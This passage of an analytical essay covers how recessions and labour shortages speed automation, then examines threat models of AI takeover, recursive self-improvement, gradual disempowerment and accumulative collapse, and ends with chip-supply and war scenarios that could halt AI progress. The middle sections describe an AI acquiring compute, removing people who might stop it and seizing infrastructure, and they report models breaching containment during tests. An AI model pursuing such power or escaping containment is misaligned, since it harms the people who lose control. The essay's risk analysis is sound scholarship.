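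Graetz and Michaels suggest that the cause may lie in American institutions, such as weaker unions or longer unemployment benefits during slumps. Weak unions fit the reorganisation explanation quite well, because a recession makes it cheaper to stop work and rearrange an office, but the firm saves little if it can't then dismiss anybody. If so, recessions speed up replacement mainly in countries where employers can easily dismiss staff. This is a guess based on one unusual country, and the data don't settle it.

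### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles, much of it cotton land that black labourers and sharecroppers farmed for white landowners. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared 163 flooded and unflooded counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, using census data from 1900 to 1970.

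They begin with why labour had been so cheap. A black worker could earn more in the North, but leaving was costly, and planters offered their own workers some protection from white violence. In Hornbeck and Naidu's model a planter could therefore pay

$$w_{\text{home}} = w_{\text{North}} - a - m,$$

where *a* is the value of the protection to the worker and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over the years. The flood reduced both. Planters controlled the refugee camps, where guards forced black people to work and beat those who tried to leave, so promises of protection lost their credibility. And families who had already lost their homes had less to give up by going to Chicago.

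By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it mostly did not recover. Farmers there mechanized gradually. The value of farm equipment was about the same in both groups in 1930, but by 1940 it was roughly 50% to 80% higher in the flooded counties, depending on the statistical controls, and by 1970 it was two to three times as high. Counties near other big Southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change. The flood also destroyed equipment, but if farmers had only replaced old machines with new ones, the gap would have opened at once and then closed.

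Landowners did not want to lose their workers. Planters had long used laws against hiring away another planter's workers, and after the flood they applied to the Red Cross to have their labourers sent back from the camps. The Delta & Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, set up its own camp and moved its workers there by special train. Land in flooded counties did not become more valuable straight away, as it should have if buyers had expected mechanised farming to bring higher profits. So the planters had probably not been overlooking a better method. Machines became worthwhile to them only after they lost their underpaid workers.

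Mechanization after the sudden loss of workers was also slow because tractors could prepare the ground but not pick cotton. Planters still needed many workers for the harvest, and mechanical cotton pickers did not become widely available until decades later. Even by 1940, the flood had led to only about one additional tractor for every 25 farms.

### The end of the bracero programme

Farmers reacted much faster where a suitable machine was already on sale. Until the end of 1964, American farms could hire Mexican seasonal workers, called braceros, under agreements between the two governments. At its height, the programme brought in almost half a million braceros a year. The US government ended it to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) assembled the first full record of how many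 braceros each state employed, and compared states that lost many workers with states that lost few or none.

They first predicted how much wages would rise in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal farm labour. If farmers could change nothing about how they worked, wages would rise about 12%. If they could only adjust the amount of equipment they used with their existing methods, the rise would be about 3%. If they could switch to a different method or crop, wages might not rise at all. The first two predictions don't fit the data. Wages in the states that had relied most on braceros grew no faster than elsewhere, and farms there did not hire more Americans.

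A tomato harvester that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought it. California growers adopted it on a large scale as soon as the braceros were gone, while Ohio growers, who had not lost workers, did not. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce or citrus, and production of most such crops in the affected states fell sharply and stayed down.

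Farms automated even though wages hadn't risen. This can happen when a machine and a worker cost nearly the same, because the slightest rise in wages makes some growers switch to machines. Their switching reduces the demand for labour and brings the wage back down, so a labour shortage leads to more machines but not to higher wages. Clemens and colleagues call their evidence for this mechanism suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on wages.

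### COVID-19 as a test

The pandemic seemed likely to speed up automation because it brought a deep recession and then a shortage of workers, and because machines don't catch diseases. In October 2020 the World Economic Forum forecast that automation could displace 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Reports* (2020). According to The Press Democrat's *Do we need humans for that job?*, economists at the International Monetary Fund had found that past pandemics encouraged firms to invest in machines, and wrote that worries about robots "seem justified". *Forced Automation by COVID-19*, a study published by the Philadelphia Fed, found that the pandemic had displaced more workers in jobs that machines could do. Based on the 2007–09 recession, it warned that such losses could become permanent.

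Two years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, *Free exchange*, The Economist's economics column, found little evidence that automation had caused unemployment, and employers in many rich countries were complaining about a shortage of workers. *Technological change and employment following the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic in Mexico*, by Conde, Filippo and colleagues, used household surveys up to mid-2022 and found no effect of technological change on total employment. The journal accepted the paper in September 2025, so it has the benefit of hindsight.

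Colombia is a partial exception. Research for the central bank, Banco de la República, found that jobs more open to automation did worse than others, and that the gap was larger and lasted longer for workers over 40. This is weak evidence that machines replaced workers. Lockdowns closed shops and restaurants, where many jobs are easy to automate in principle, so those jobs would have disappeared for a while even if nobody had bought a machine.

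*COVID-19 Pandemic and Changes in Employer Skill Requirements* finds that American employers asked for less education and experience in online job advertisements during the pandemic, whereas they had asked for more after 2008. The study also concludes that labour shortages did promote automation, so the second mechanism may have operated in some industries, but on too small a scale to show up in unemployment.

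The forecasts probably failed because the jobs people lost were often ones that no good machine could do, such as waiting tables or cleaning hotel rooms. The recession was also very short. Governments replaced much of the income that households and firms had lost, and customers came back before most firms could have redesigned how they worked, so the quickest way to reopen a restaurant was to rehire the staff.

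### What a shock needs in order to speed up replacement

The most important condition for a labour shortage to speed up automation is that a usable machine exists. California's growers bought the machine available for tomatoes, but they had none for strawberries and grew fewer of them. The planters of 1927 had a machine for only part of the work and took decades to mechanise the rest.

Firms also need money to buy machines and change how they work. A recession that begins with a banking crisis could plausibly hold automation back just when reorganising is cheapest, though none of these studies isolates the effect of finance.

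For a recession to speed up automation, customers then have to return. If they never do, the firm shrinks or closes, and its workers lose their jobs because of the slump, not because a machine replaced them. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, output recovered but employment in routine jobs did not. But if demand returns within weeks, as it did for many firms in 2020, managers have no quiet period in which to reorganise.

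### AI in the next recession

The United States has had no recession since ChatGPT came out, so American data can't yet show how firms would use AI in one. The closest comparison is the hiring slump of 2025, but nobody knows how much AI contributed to young people's employment losses during it.

AI can do many office tasks but few whole jobs. That could be enough for a firm that is cutting staff anyway, because the remaining employees can check the AI's output and do what it can't. In a slump, they may also have time to learn how to work this way.

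Financing is less of an obstacle to adopting AI than it was to buying tractors or robots, because a firm can rent AI by the month and cancel if it doesn't work well. The firm needs little credit, although it still has to pay to train staff and organize its data. AI companies are more exposed to a loss of funding, and after the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, a recession might begin with them. Whether demand would return depends on the cause of the recession, which nobody can know in advance.

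If all three conditions held, the same amount of automation would hurt many more people than it does now. Suppose AI could already save a firm of 1,000 people 8% of its work, but busy managers automate only 2% a year. If 100 people leave each year for ordinary reasons, the firm can cut 80 jobs over four years without dismissing anyone. In a recession, it cuts the same 80 jobs at once. Fewer people quit in a slump, so perhaps only 50 leave that year. Even if the firm hires nobody, it has to dismiss 30 people, in addition to any it dismisses because of lower sales. Many of those 30 will earn less for years.

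The bracero study suggests that as retirements and tighter immigration reduce the supply of workers in the United States, employers will automate where they can and produce less where they can't. Much of the work immigrants do is physical, such as farm, construction and kitchen work, and current AI is of little use for it. Retirements also reduce the supply of office workers, so they are more likely than tighter immigration to lead firms to use AI.

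The next recession will be a fairly clear test of whether non-routine office and professional jobs, such as programming and financial analysis, have begun to decline as routine jobs did, with losses in recessions that are not recovered afterwards. Since 1967 employment in these non-routine jobs has grown about 80% relative to population, and recessions have only interrupted the growth, but they are among the jobs most exposed to AI. The decline will have begun if employment in them is still falling a year and a half after output recovers, as routine employment was after 1991.

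## How people could lose control: suddenly, gradually, or by a shock after long weakening

People could lose control suddenly if AI improves so fast that the systems or their owners gain power before anyone can react. They could also lose it gradually, as governments and markets that no longer need people slowly stop serving them. Or many smaller harms could weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have absorbed. A recession that speeds up automation isn't enough by itself, because it can put millions of people out of work without making it harder for them to vote or switch off a machine.

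### How AI research could speed itself up

The argument for a sudden loss of control starts with the fact that AI can do AI research. Better AI does more of the research, which then produces even better AI. How fast this loop runs depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

Suppose a lab takes twelve months to double the capability of its AI, and every doubling also doubles the speed of its research. Let *b* be the amount of research a doubling needs relative to the previous doubling. Each doubling then takes *b*/2 times as long as the last. If *b* is less than 2, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the time for all of them together is finite:

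$$12\left(1 + \frac{b}{2} + \left(\frac{b}{2}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{12}{1 - b/2}\ \text{months}.$$

With *b* at 1.5, this comes to 48 months. Only four doublings are complete after three years, and nearly all the rest happen in the fourth year. Something would run out before capability became infinite. Even so, a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would see one doubling in that time at the start and a great many near the end. If *b* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does more of the work. Nobody knows the value of *b* for AI research.

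Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, predicts that the leading American labs will have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of staff within a few years, nearly all of them AI systems. But extra staff do little to shorten some steps in research. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, research becomes only 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research could become at most five times as fast unless AI took over the other 20% as well.

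Much of that last fifth is likely to be experiments, which need scarce chips. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that a shortage of memory chips and a retreat from open research were limiting AI's growth, though he thought the slower pace might be a good thing (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Companies also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving more users. A shortage of chips slows the loop but doesn't set a fixed limit, because better AI might learn more from each experiment.

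Investors are betting that labs can get past these limits. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. This funding is evidence of what investors think is possible, but it is only weak evidence that a self-improvement loop has started.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

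Google DeepMind's safety report for its flagship model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's research from AI as of October. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

A Russian trade-press article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind this finding. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person's input. Engineers handed 7.5% of changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September. If those changes were as much work as the others and agents now made them instantly, coding would speed up by at most 14%, not counting AI's help with the remaining changes. People still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong.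 Argon solves only about half the tasks in an internal test.

The lab also combines 92 tests into an index of its models' capability. The index has risen 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace is not statistically significant and could be chance, but half a year is also a short time to detect a modest acceleration. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power. The assessment also draws on a survey of only 12 senior staff, all of whom were judging their own employer.

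In late November, however, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development. Neither article gives a measurement to support these claims.

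The two accounts may partly describe different periods, because Google released its Neon model in November, after the safety report. They may also use different standards. An engineer who has Gemini write code for the next Gemini is using AI to improve AI, even if a chip shortage keeps the next model from arriving sooner. The report is better evidence because it has figures that could have shown a speed-up, but it can't rule out an acceleration that began in the autumn. A company also has commercial reasons both to describe its models as self-improving and to rate their risks as low.

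Figures from other labs are hard to interpret too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra lines are not necessarily useful, and a lab can write code much faster without finding better ideas to test.

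### From better AI to a seizure of power

A lab could make years of progress in a month without anyone losing control, if it kept the result contained and used it responsibly. A sudden loss of control therefore also requires that the system or its owner have a reason to take power and a means of doing so.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the usual reasoning about a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. The reasoning rests on two claims developed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. The other is that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips therefore has a reason to take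 over factories and get rid of people who might stop it.

The same loop that improves the system also gives it the means to take control from people. It acquires computing power, which makes it more capable and helps it acquire more. Kasirzadeh sees no natural check on this loop like the shortage of prey that eventually limits predators. A system that can reach power grids, factories and financial markets could affect all of them before governments agreed on a response.

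The owner of a perfectly obedient system could use it to similar effect. A company or a general with much better AI than anyone else might break into rivals' computers, manipulate elections or run an army that needed few soldiers. Everyone except a small group would then have lost control of the machines.

The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to physical power. A system can copy software in seconds, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs suppliers and electricity. Rival labs may have systems nearly as good, which could help governments defend themselves. A system could gain access to other people's computers more easily than it could gain physical power. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems several times during tests. These cases are good evidence that labs can fail to contain their models, but much weaker evidence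 that a model could keep power once people tried to take it back.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any leap in AI capability and without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. If machines supply the work and thought, these systems can neglect people with little harm to themselves, and people become less able to steer them. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can carry on without the strikers.

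The economy is the easiest case to follow. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI does the work, the money goes to its owners, and firms have more reason to serve them or AI-run firms.

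People could become richer in this economy and still lose influence. Suppose total spending is $100 and consumers account for $70 of it. Then the economy grows tenfold and consumers' spending doubles to $140. They can buy more of most goods, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. If the price of land also rises tenfold, they can afford only a fifth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment, and use absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet even basic needs. Competition for land, energy and raw materials could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

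Firms would have several reasons to keep handing work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few such obligations for AI. Expecting automation can also help bring it about. If students think AI will soon do translation, fewer of them train as translators, and employers who can't find translators then have to use AI.

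Governments need people to pay taxes, fight, and carry out orders. This has given rulers a reason to educate their populations and to share some power with them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep them loyal. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would remove much of that check. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, people might need AI to understand their rights.

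The claim about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural material, and harmful ideas could eventually spread among them without needing healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later make other companies' models behave in the same way. The harm was minor, and people spread Sydney because they found it entertaining, so this is a weak example of culture spreading independently of human taste.

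These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that earned more from AI would have more money to lobby governments and advertise to the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a sensible remedy for one loss could make people more vulnerable to another. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people could buy food without working, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Rules against harmful AI-made content would protect people from manipulation but give the government more influence over what they read.

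All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Chin likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors, and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen after AI is built, as it spreads through society.

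The argument probably overstates how far influence depends on being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while people were needed can outlast that need, perhaps for generations. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still taxes its citizens and depends on their labour. No country has yet tested whether voting rights would survive if hardly anyone were needed.

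Progress along this route is also very limited so far. Young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, but the labour market as a whole shows no widespread displacement. Rising wages would not show that workers are safe, however. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on work by Korinek and Suh, sketch a path on which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Wages can rise at first because better machines can make the essential tasks that people still do more valuable.

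### Smaller harms that prepare a collapse

Gradual disempowerment does not require a crisis, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken a society until a crisis in which it collapses permanently. Climate change is a partial analogy, since each emission seems minor and the damage comes from the total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals can enter critical networks through connected household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Mass surveillance has become routine in democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and companies have blocked the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The world economy has split into an American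 and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

In one scenario of a shock after long weakening, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under conditions they weren't designed for. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts become wars, and civilisation may not recover.

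The same attack might have caused only a bad week in 2025. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let the chance that a year brings a shock larger than *x* be e^(−*x*), and let a society fail if the shock is larger than its resilience *R*. The yearly chance of failure is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = e^{-R}.$$

| Resilience | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of failure within ten years |
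|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 77% |

A fall in resilience from 5 to 2 makes failure about 20 times as likely in any year, even though shocks have become no larger or more frequent. A society with a resilience of 5 would survive a cyberattack of size 3, for example, but one with a resilience of 2 would collapse. An inquiry after the collapse might conclude that the attack was the cause and overlook the earlier loss of resilience.

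In this model, a decade without failure is also poor evidence of safety. If resilience falls steadily from 5 to 2 over ten years, there is still about a 60% chance that no failure occurs in that time. People would then have a good safety record just when the danger had become severe. The exact numbers depend on the assumed distribution of shock sizes. If the chance of a shock larger than *x* were 1/*x*² instead (for *x* above 1), the same fall in resilience would raise the yearly risk about sixfold, from 4% to 25%.

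The claim that a severe crisis would become permanent is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the global spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it is also evidence of recovery, because customers and jobs returned in many countries within two years. Interconnection also helps countries recover, since an undamaged country can send food, engineers and spare parts to others. A permanent collapse would require a crisis that damaged nearly every country at once, or destroyed knowledge and institutions that survivors could not rebuild.

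### Jedlička's critique and the idea of a social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts leave out people's ability to fight back. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include positive feedback, in which each harm makes further harm more likely, but leave out negative feedback, in which harm leads people to act to reduce it. For example, a government may tighten banking rules after a crash. Jedlička thinks this omission makes both scenarios much less plausible, because technological change has often provoked organised resistance.

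People's reactions to AI depend on what they believe about it, whether or not those beliefs are true. A sound bank can fail if customers withdraw their money because they think it is about to fail. Similarly, workers may organise against AI because they blame it for layoffs that had other causes. Jedlička expects some groups to defend AI because they rely on it for income or companionship, and others to oppose it because they have lost work or feel that it restricts their freedom. Jedlička also doubts that the European Union, the United States and China would all drift into the same kind of disempowerment, because the European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies and public debate.

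These arguments lead to the concept of a social singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI begins to improve so fast that life changes beyond recognition. A social singularity is a break in society caused by the expectation of such a point. It occurs when people's reactions become powerful enough to redirect the development or use of AI, which can happen before the technology arrives. Unlike a bank run, which causes the failure customers fear, a social singularity could prevent the event people expect, for example if fear of self-improving AI led governments to ban it.

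Some responses to AI already run ahead of the evidence in this way. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, in September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, the month before Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. The same expectation attracts investors to self-improving AI, so it can speed up development as well as stop it. Announcing a bill also falls far short of a break in society. Jedlička does not say how powerful reactions must be to count as a social singularity, which makes one hard to recognise until it is over.

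Jedlička concedes that the paper doesn't offer a complete predictive model and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public does. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years until unrest broke out with little warning.

### Whether resistance would come in time

The charge that conflict is missing is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, and explain why each could become less effective. They also consider the objection that states, markets and culture might keep each other in check, and argue that their influence on one another can just as easily do harm. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, and its diagram allows for temporary recoveries. Kasirzadeh also describes resistance to surveillance that leads governments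 to watch people more closely.

Jedlička has a stronger objection if the complaint is that resistance in these accounts hardly ever succeeds. The resilience model shows that this assumption can change the result completely. Suppose AI-related harms reduce resilience by 0.3 a year, but every shock larger than 1 that a society survives leads to reforms that restore 0.5. Such shocks come in about 37% of years, so reforms add about 0.18 a year on average, and resilience takes roughly 26 years to fall from 5 to 2, instead of ten. If each of these shocks restores a full point, resilience rises on average and the collapse becomes less likely over time. By treating recoveries as temporary, Kasirzadeh in effect assumes that repairs are smaller than the damage, but the paper gives no measurements of either.

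Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that people may resist too late. They can resist effectively while employers need their labour and governments need their taxes and loyalty, but perhaps not once software can predict protests and machines can do the policing. A government can also be afraid to restrict AI while a rival country uses it freely. That pressure is strong for weapons but weaker for services such as teaching or home care, which few countries supply to each other. Jedlička's prediction of lasting differences between countries may therefore hold only in some parts of life.

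As firms automate, people's power declines later than their share of the work. If a delivery company automates eight of the ten tasks in each delivery, but the other two are essential, the people who do those two can still stop every delivery by striking. Their leverage may even increase, because fewer people need to strike to halt the business. They lose that leverage when machines learn the last two tasks. People could therefore keep most of their power until late in the process and then lose it quickly, so they may not organise in time to prevent the loss.

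### Where the predictions differ

Jedlička's critique applies least to a takeover completed within weeks, because mass movements take time to organise. The three mechanisms also imply different predictions that researchers could test against evidence.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Shock after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | AI labs' progress speeds up sharply | People's share of income and decisions falls, and states rely less on taxing work | Attacks and accidents of a given size do more damage and take longer to repair |
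| Final step | An AI system or its owner seizes power | No single event | A shock that need not involve AI |
| Effect of AI that obeys its users | Prevents a takeover by the system, but not by its owner | Does not prevent it | Prevents some harms, but not misuse |

Today's calm labour market is modest evidence that gradual disempowerment is not far advanced, since people mostly remain necessary. It is almost no evidence about a sudden takeover, because a lab could automate its own research while nearly everyone else kept their jobs. To test the accumulative hypothesis, researchers could compare how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies recover from similar failures in different years, since employment is the wrong measure for it.

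The early signs can also appear together. A government that relies on AI for policing is easier for a hostile system or its owner to take over, and a population that no longer trusts official information would find it harder to organise a response. Faster research would leave people less time to resist gradual disempowerment.

The mechanisms differ most in what would happen if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A takeover that depended on a further leap in capability could not happen while the halt lasted. Gradual disempowerment could continue for some time, because firms have not yet put much of today's AI to use. A society that had already lost resilience would remain fragile until it retrained people, repaired its infrastructure and rebuilt trust in its institutions, even if it switched off its newest machines.

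## Halts nobody chooses: war, lost chip supply, market crashes and population decline

AI could stop improving without anyone deciding to stop it. Labs have built better models largely by using more computing each year, and most of that computing runs on chips made in Taiwan. The computing also costs so much that most of the biggest companies building it now spend more than their operations bring in. A war or a financial crash could therefore interrupt progress within months. Population decline would take generations to do the same, by leaving fewer people to come up with new ideas.

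### Chips from one island

Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain. An AI chip also needs fast memory beside it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins the two. American factories don't remove this dependence yet. TSMC plans six in Arizona, but only one is running, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Chips made in the United States still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* reports.

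China could interrupt this supply without invading Taiwan. In Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026), Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution argues that China would rather pressure the island into submitting, and analysts say military exercises and ship inspections could scare off insurers and shipping companies. American intelligence agencies think China's leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for taking the island.

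A blockade could also cut off the fuel that keeps the factories running, and power cuts easily disrupt chip-making. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's association, SIA, lists several cases. In December 2020 a one-hour power cut at a single Taiwanese factory affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. In 1999 an earthquake shut Taiwan's main chip-making district for six days, and memory prices tripled.

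BCG and SIA estimate that replacing Taiwan's chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. Their figure is five years old and probably too low, since demand for advanced chips has grown enormously. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* considers replacement nearly impossible even over several years. The danger should shrink, since SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) predicts that the United States, Europe and Japan will all have leading-edge factories by 2032.

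China could not keep Taiwan's chip factories running just by seizing them. According to Defense Priorities, an American think tank, the factories depend on supplies from the United States and its allies, and those supplies would stop after an invasion. For example, one European company, ASML, makes practically all the machines that print the finest circuits.

The economic damage would reach far beyond AI. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) describes a confidential 2022 analysis for the chip industry that estimated the loss at 11% of American output and 16% of China's. The American figure is about twice the loss in the 2008 recession and doesn't account for deaths in the fighting.

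### The chips already running

Existing AI services would keep running for years after the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of all the AI chips delivered so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 of these chips, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. The research firm TrendForce cites an estimate that about 9% of chips would fail each year at this rate. The estimate counts every interruption as a dead chip, so the true rate may be lower. Sean Goedecke, who has collected cloud companies' statements about their hardware, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use.

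Labs normally stop using chips for their most ambitious work long before the chips break. Epoch AI found that labs last used recent chip designs to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip can become worthless because newer ones do far more with the same electricity. But this only happens if newer chips keep arriving. If the supply were cut off, owners would have good reason to run old chips until they broke.

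If 9% of chips failed each year and no new ones were made, three-quarters would still work after three years. But the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and three more years at that pace would multiply it by 27. The world would therefore have about one thirty-sixth of the computing it would otherwise have had.

The leading labs could keep growing for a while by outbidding others for chips, since Epoch AI finds that they don't use most of the world's AI computing. A lab with a tenth of the total could in principle grow tenfold, but only by taking all the rest. Long before that, computing would become so expensive that some firms would go back to using people.

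### How much slower AI would improve

Researchers often measure AI agents by their time horizon, the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how this depends on computing:

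$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the computing used for training, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *E* is the computing used for experiments that improve them. The exponent β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. Labs use computing both to train models and to find better algorithms, so it counts twice. Since computing and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth of computing would halve the growth of the time horizon.

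As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family's models share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a common slope explained about 91% of the variation within families. They call this evidence limited, and the relationship flattens somewhat for the largest models.

Even a slowdown in computing growth can delay AI progress by years. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth from about 2028. In the model, this moves the date when AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows why the growth rate matters. If the length of tasks AI can complete took twice as long to double, AI would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years later. The delay would be only 0.6 years if that length fell by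 half once and then grew as before.

A chip cutoff would end the growth of computing. Algorithms would still improve in this model, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1 and the computing used for experiments stays fixed, algorithms would be about five times as efficient after three years, instead of the 43 times they would reach at the current rate. The fivefold gain would still be a substantial overhang, which labs could exploit once new chips arrived.

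The model assumes that experiments limit progress, so it rules out AI systems doing research that speeds up their own improvement without more chips. If they can do this, a war over Taiwan might come too late to prevent a sudden takeover by an AI system or its owner. The war would also affect countries unequally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on having advanced chips made abroad. If China no longer needed Taiwan's chips by the time war began, its labs could keep improving their models while progress at American labs stopped.

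### Nuclear war and recovery

A nuclear war could also stop existing chips from running by cutting off their electricity. Data centres need constant power, and their backup generators run only while there is fuel. If the grid failed for a year, even undamaged chips could be useless. Survivors would probably use any remaining power to pump water and refrigerate food.

How long AI research stayed halted would depend partly on how much of the economy survived. The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, according to the economist Robin Hanson's essay *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. At that pace, the world would need about 24 years to recover from losing half its output, and about 80 years to recover from losing 90%.

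Recovery can be much faster when people are rebuilding what they already know how to make. West Germany and Japan recovered this way after 1945, and Hiroshima regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s. But West Germany and Japan could trade with countries the war had barely damaged, and few such countries might be left after a large nuclear war.

Survivors would have some advantages over the people who first industrialised. They would know what was possible, and would have books, some trained engineers and a lot of scrap metal. But earlier generations have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so cheap energy would be harder to find.

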